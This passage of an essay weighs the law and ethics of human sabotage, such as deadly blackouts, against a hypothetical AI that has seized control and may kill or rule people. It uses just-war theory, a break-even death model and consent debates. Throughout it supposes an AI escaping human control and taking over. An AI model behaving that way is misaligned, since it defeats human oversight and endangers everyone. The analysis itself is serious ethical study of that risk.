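Even governments that accept the exception disagree about how much harm it allows. Canada's manual advises against destruction that would leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move. Israel's 1998 manual allowed a retreating army to use scorched-earth tactics even if this hurt its own population, while a Swiss manual from 1987 banned the practice outright. By the Canadian standard, no resistance movement could justify a blackout long enough to lead to famine.

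However, the resistance might not need the exception. Article 54 is about denying sustenance, and an AI needs no food or water. People who cut a power line to stop computers could say that they never meant to deprive anyone of them. That claim is plausible for a power line, but much less so for a waterworks.

Attackers would still have to obey the general rules on attacks. The target must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and the expected harm to civilians must not be "excessive" compared with the direct military advantage. Attackers must warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They may not use methods whose effects they can't limit as the treaty requires, and cascading failures could make the effects of a blackout very hard to limit. A local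 outage of a few hours might pass these tests, but it is difficult to see how a continental outage lasting months could.

It isn't clear that the law of war would apply to a fight against an AI, because no treaty settles whether an AI can be a party to a war. If lawyers treated the conflict as a civil war, similar protections would apply, as International cyber law: interactive toolkit's *Objects indispensable to the survival of the civilian population* explains. But the treaty article for civil wars has no exception for a party's own territory.

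Outside war, the law is usually stricter. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court overturned a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that the state could not kill innocent passengers to save people on the ground, even if the passengers would soon have died anyway. But it left open whether people might have to give up their lives to save the whole political community from destruction, which is closer to what a resistance would claim.

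Judges have sometimes been lenient about honest mistakes. *In re List and Others* (1948) was the trial of senior German officers before an American tribunal at Nuremberg. One defendant was General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had burned much of northern Norway because he expected the Red Army to pursue him, which it mostly did not. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge because, from what he knew at the time, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary. The same reasoning might help a resistance that wrongly believed an AI was about to kill everyone. But that charge concerned the destruction of property, and a resistance might have to answer for thousands of deaths.

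### Intended and foreseen deaths

Most writers on just war distinguish between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. A resistance group that cuts the power to stop a data centre may know that patients will die, but their deaths don't help its plan. If the group instead wants the blackout to kill the skilled workers the AI depends on, or to make people hungry enough to rebel, its plan works only if people suffer. That is much harder to justify, even if the power cut is identical.

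In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (2010), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan limits his argument to harm caused as a side effect. He notes that Michael Walzer, the best-known modern writer on just war, has conceded that even intentionally killing civilians may be permissible in a "supreme emergency". If anything counts as such an emergency, an AI about to kill everyone surely does.

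Even with this distinction, a resistance must count the deaths it foresees. Those deaths must be proportionate to the good it can reasonably expect to achieve, and there is no agreed numerical standard for what is proportionate.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows roughly where sabotage stops saving lives. Let d be the share of people who will die if nobody resists, s the share killed by the sabotage and any reprisals, and p the chance that sabotage restores human control. If the sabotage fails, the survivors face the same danger as before.

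With sabotage, a share s dies first. There is then a chance of 1 − p that the AI stays in control and kills a share d of those who are left. The expected share of deaths is

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)d

This is lower than d only when

s < pd / (1 − (1 − p)d)

The table gives the largest share of people that sabotage could kill before raising the expected number of deaths. The numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows d or p for a real AI.

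| Deaths if nobody resists (d) | 5% chance of success | 20% chance of success | 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 82% |
| 100% | Any loss short of everyone | Any loss short of everyone | Any loss short of everyone |

A year at the death rates seen in real outages would kill about 0.4% of a population, and hunger could make the total far higher. If an AI would kill a tenth of the population and sabotage had a 20% chance of stopping it, the sabotage would save an expected 2% of the population. A short outage would kill far fewer people than that limit, but a famine would kill far more.

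The bottom row looks absurd. If everyone will die anyway, a plan that kills 99% of people for a one-in-a-million chance of success still passes, because any chance of survivors is better than none. This is partly because the model counts deaths but ignores when they happen. Suppose the AI will kill everyone in ten years, but people who regain control can expect to live another 40. With a 20% chance of success, those who survive the sabotage have 16 years left on average (0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10), compared with ten if nobody acts. Sabotage then increases the total years of life only if it kills fewer than 37.5% of people.

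The model also compares sabotage only with doing nothing, whereas under the just war tradition, people should choose the least harmful means that will work. Suppose d is 50%. If a resistance causes a blackout that kills 5% of people and has a 20% chance of success, an average of 43% of people die in total. If it takes a more limited action that kills 0.1% and has a 15% chance, the average is slightly lower, at about 42.6%. A resistance that considered only its chance of success would choose the blackout, even though more people would die on average.

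### If the resistance is wrong about the AI

People considering resistance would be unsure whether the AI meant to kill them, neglect them or look after them. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone and a 90% chance that it will kill nobody. The average value of d is then 10%. With a 20% chance of success, the limit falls from almost everyone to about 2%.

They might also be wrong that anyone has lost control. A human cyberattack, for example, could look like the work of an AI, and the sabotage would then kill people for no benefit. If there is only an even chance that control is lost, the average value of d halves to 5%, and the limit drops to about 1%.

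These calculations show why fear of extinction is a poor guide by itself. A resistance that treats the worst case as certain could justify almost any loss. If it allows for its doubts, it can justify only a small fraction as much, and how much depends heavily on probabilities that people would mostly be guessing.

### What freedom is worth

If an AI rules people and keeps them all alive, d is zero, so sabotage that killed anyone would never be justified under the model. Few people think about ordinary wars of independence this way. McMahan lists a serious loss of political liberty, alongside death and injury, among the harms a just war can prevent.

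The model could measure the value of freedom by the risk of death people would accept for it. Suppose they consider permanent rule by an AI as bad as a 1% chance of being killed. Sabotage with a 20% chance of success could then be justified if it killed up to 0.2% of them. In a country of 340 million, that is nearly 700,000 people. At the usual death rate for outages, it would take about 200 days for that many to die, but hunger would probably kill that many much sooner.

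The 1% is an invented figure, and people would disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A political prisoner might accept far more to be free, while someone whose child is in intensive care might accept none. If a resistance chose one number for everybody, it would be exercising the same kind of power over people's lives that it objected to in the AI.

### Future generations

Human extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because civilisation might otherwise continue for a very long time. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that at least 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. If so, raising humanity's chance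 of survival by one in a million is worth ten billion lives on average, which is more than the number of people alive today.

A resistance that accepted this arithmetic could defend killing billions of people for a tiny improvement in the odds, which is a strong reason to distrust the arithmetic. The result depends on a minute probability that nobody can measure, and a small error could turn the expected benefit into an expected loss. A worldwide blackout might also prevent civilisation from recovering. If the sabotage raised the risk of permanent collapse by as much as it lowered the risk from the AI, future generations would gain nothing from the deaths.

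Other objections don't depend on the numbers. Some philosophers think that never being born wrongs nobody, whereas stopping a patient's ventilator wrongs the patient. Others accept that future people matter but deny that benefits to them can override a living person's right not to be killed. William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that the long-term future should be a moral priority, but he warns against naive calculations that justify harm by its good consequences.

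The purpose of the fight may affect which benefits count. In *Proportionality and Just Cause* (2014), McMahan discusses when a war's good effects may count if they are independent of its just cause. Preventing extinction is plainly part of the cause when the resistance is fighting an AI that intends to kill everyone, but a resistance fighting an AI that merely governs badly can't cite trillions of future lives to justify the deaths.

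It seems reasonable to give future people some weight given good evidence that extinction is likely and that the plan has a real chance of preventing it. Without that evidence, the deaths of people alive now are the only certain part of the calculation.

### Harming people to save them

In McMahan's main example, a government has imprisoned 100 innocent civilians and will kill 50 of them at random. Rescuers can save them in one of two ways. One will kill five of the prisoners as a side effect, and the other will kill five bystanders in a neutral country. McMahan thinks the rescuers should choose the first, because it raises every prisoner's chance of survival from 50% to 95%, and because people who stand to gain from a rescue should bear its risks before uninvolved people do.

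McMahan calls the prisoners "expected beneficiaries" because the rescue lowers their overall risk, even counting the new dangers it creates. The break-even limit applies the same test to a whole population. Below that limit, an average person is safer if the resistance acts. But a resistance that shut down a power grid shared with a country the AI did not control would also kill bystanders there, and those deaths are much harder to justify under his argument.

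Unlike the prisoners, people in a blackout do not all face the same risk. The next table assumes that the AI would kill half the population regardless of health and that sabotage has a 20% chance of success. The blackout risks are invented.

| Person | Risk of dying in the blackout | Total risk if nobody resists | Total risk with sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adult with stored food | 1% | 50% | 41% |
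| Frail care-home resident | 30% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialysis patient | 95% | 50% | 97% |

The sabotage benefits the healthy adult but harms the other two. McMahan accepts that some people expected to benefit from a war may later become its victims, because everyone had reason to want it when it began. That reasoning doesn't apply to the dialysis patient, who never had reason to want the blackout. The poor would often be in a similar position, because they have less food at home, are less likely to own a generator and find it harder to leave.

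In *Harming the Beneficiaries of Humanitarian Intervention*, Eggert (2018) argues that McMahan's principle fails even for many people who would gain on average. She agrees that it makes sense to break a man's arm while pulling him back from a cliff edge, because he is better off alive with a broken arm. But if the rescue has a 50% chance of killing him, and another method has a 50% chance of killing a bystander, she doesn't see why he should be the one to bear the risk. Nothing can compensate him if he dies. He is also in danger only because somebody wronged him, which is an odd reason to give him less protection.

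Rescuers can't simply assume that he would agree, either, since he might prefer to be saved at somebody else's risk. Eggert considers the reply that everyone would accept a risky rescue beforehand if nobody knew who would die. This reply is more persuasive, but it depends on nobody knowing, and in a blackout doctors could name many of the victims in advance.

Eggert's argument implies that fighting on people's behalf doesn't entitle a resistance to discount their deaths. She doesn't rule out rescuers exposing people to grave risks, but the resistance would need a different justification, such as preventing a much greater evil. Saving slightly more people than it killed would not be enough, so the break-even limit is better understood as a maximum than as permission to kill that many.

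The resistance could reduce this unfairness by finding generators for the patients first, or by choosing a plan that was more dangerous for its own members. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO's pilots flew above the range of Serbian guns. None of them died, but bombing from that height was less accurate, and Eggert cites an estimate of 500 civilian deaths. McMahan thinks critics were right to object. Saboteurs would have a similar advantage, because they would know when the power would fail and could store food and water while their neighbours did not.

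### Who may decide

Soldiers normally need their government's permission to go to war. McMahan argues that this requirement can lapse if, for example, an enemy captures the capital and cuts the government off. The requirement mainly stops soldiers from starting unjust wars, and the government's approval doesn't make a war just. People who had lost their government to an AI could therefore be justified in acting without it, but only if their cause, their chance of success and the expected harm already justified the fight.

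Letting any group decide for itself would be dangerous. If 20 groups could each cause a blackout, and each independently had a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an AI had taken over, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would act by mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the "unilateralist's curse" in 2016. Groups therefore have good reason to consult one another and to hold back if most of the others disagree, although an AI that controlled communications could make consultation difficult.

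Official authority does less to justify such losses if those who hold it don't use it carefully. The Dutch government in exile had the authority to call the railway strike in 1944, but its ministers hardly discussed how the strike would affect the food supply.

Many philosophers think the people at risk should also have a say. Parry (2025), in *Intervention and Consent*, reports a common view that rebels may fight only if the population they claim to defend supports them. One reason is that people who oppose a rescue may obstruct it, but Parry considers respect for their right to run their own lives more important. He also explains that real consent is hard to get because people under an oppressive regime often can't speak freely, and false information or intimidation can make their answers invalid. An AI that controlled the news could both misinform and intimidate people.

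Parry suggests several substitutes for asking everyone when rescuers can't do so. They could consult a representative sample, or people from the same community who live abroad. They could look for decisions the community made earlier, or ask what it would want, given its values. As a last resort, they might go ahead as long as people had not clearly refused. Parry thinks this weakest standard is most suitable when the abuses are extreme and the rescue poses little risk to the population. A long blackout would pose too much risk to meet that standard, even if the AI were murderous. If the AI kept people alive, a resistance would have very little excuse for acting without explicit consent.

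The people affected would almost never all consent, and a city blackout can't be limited to those who do. Some philosophers conclude that a minority's refusal shouldn't matter, because otherwise a few people could prevent everyone else's rescue. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, proposes a compromise in which those who refuse can't veto the rescue, but rescuers must treat them like bystanders. Rescuers must count the harm to these people in full and may not count the benefit of saving them.

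Suppose a blackout would save 120,000 people from an AI and kill 50,000, at the same rates among those who agree to it and those who refuse. If half the population refuses, the resistance can count 60,000 people saved among those who agree against 25,000 killed among those who refuse. If three-quarters refuse, the count is 30,000 saved against 37,500 killed, and the plan is not justified. Bowen's approach therefore gives a resistance a reason to find out what people want, even when it is confident it knows what is good for them. It also accounts better for the dialysis patient, whose consent nobody could reasonably presume.

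People could make some of these decisions while they can still debate them freely. Parry describes a proposal by the philosopher Massimo Renzo that communities should record in advance when they would accept outside intervention. A parliament could similarly set out what evidence would justify an emergency shutdown of an AI, who could order one and how much harm would be acceptable. A vote wouldn't bind people who changed their minds or children born later, and an AI could read the rules and try to stay just below the threshold for a shutdown. But sick and disabled people could take part in the debate and demand backup power for their treatment before agreeing to anything.
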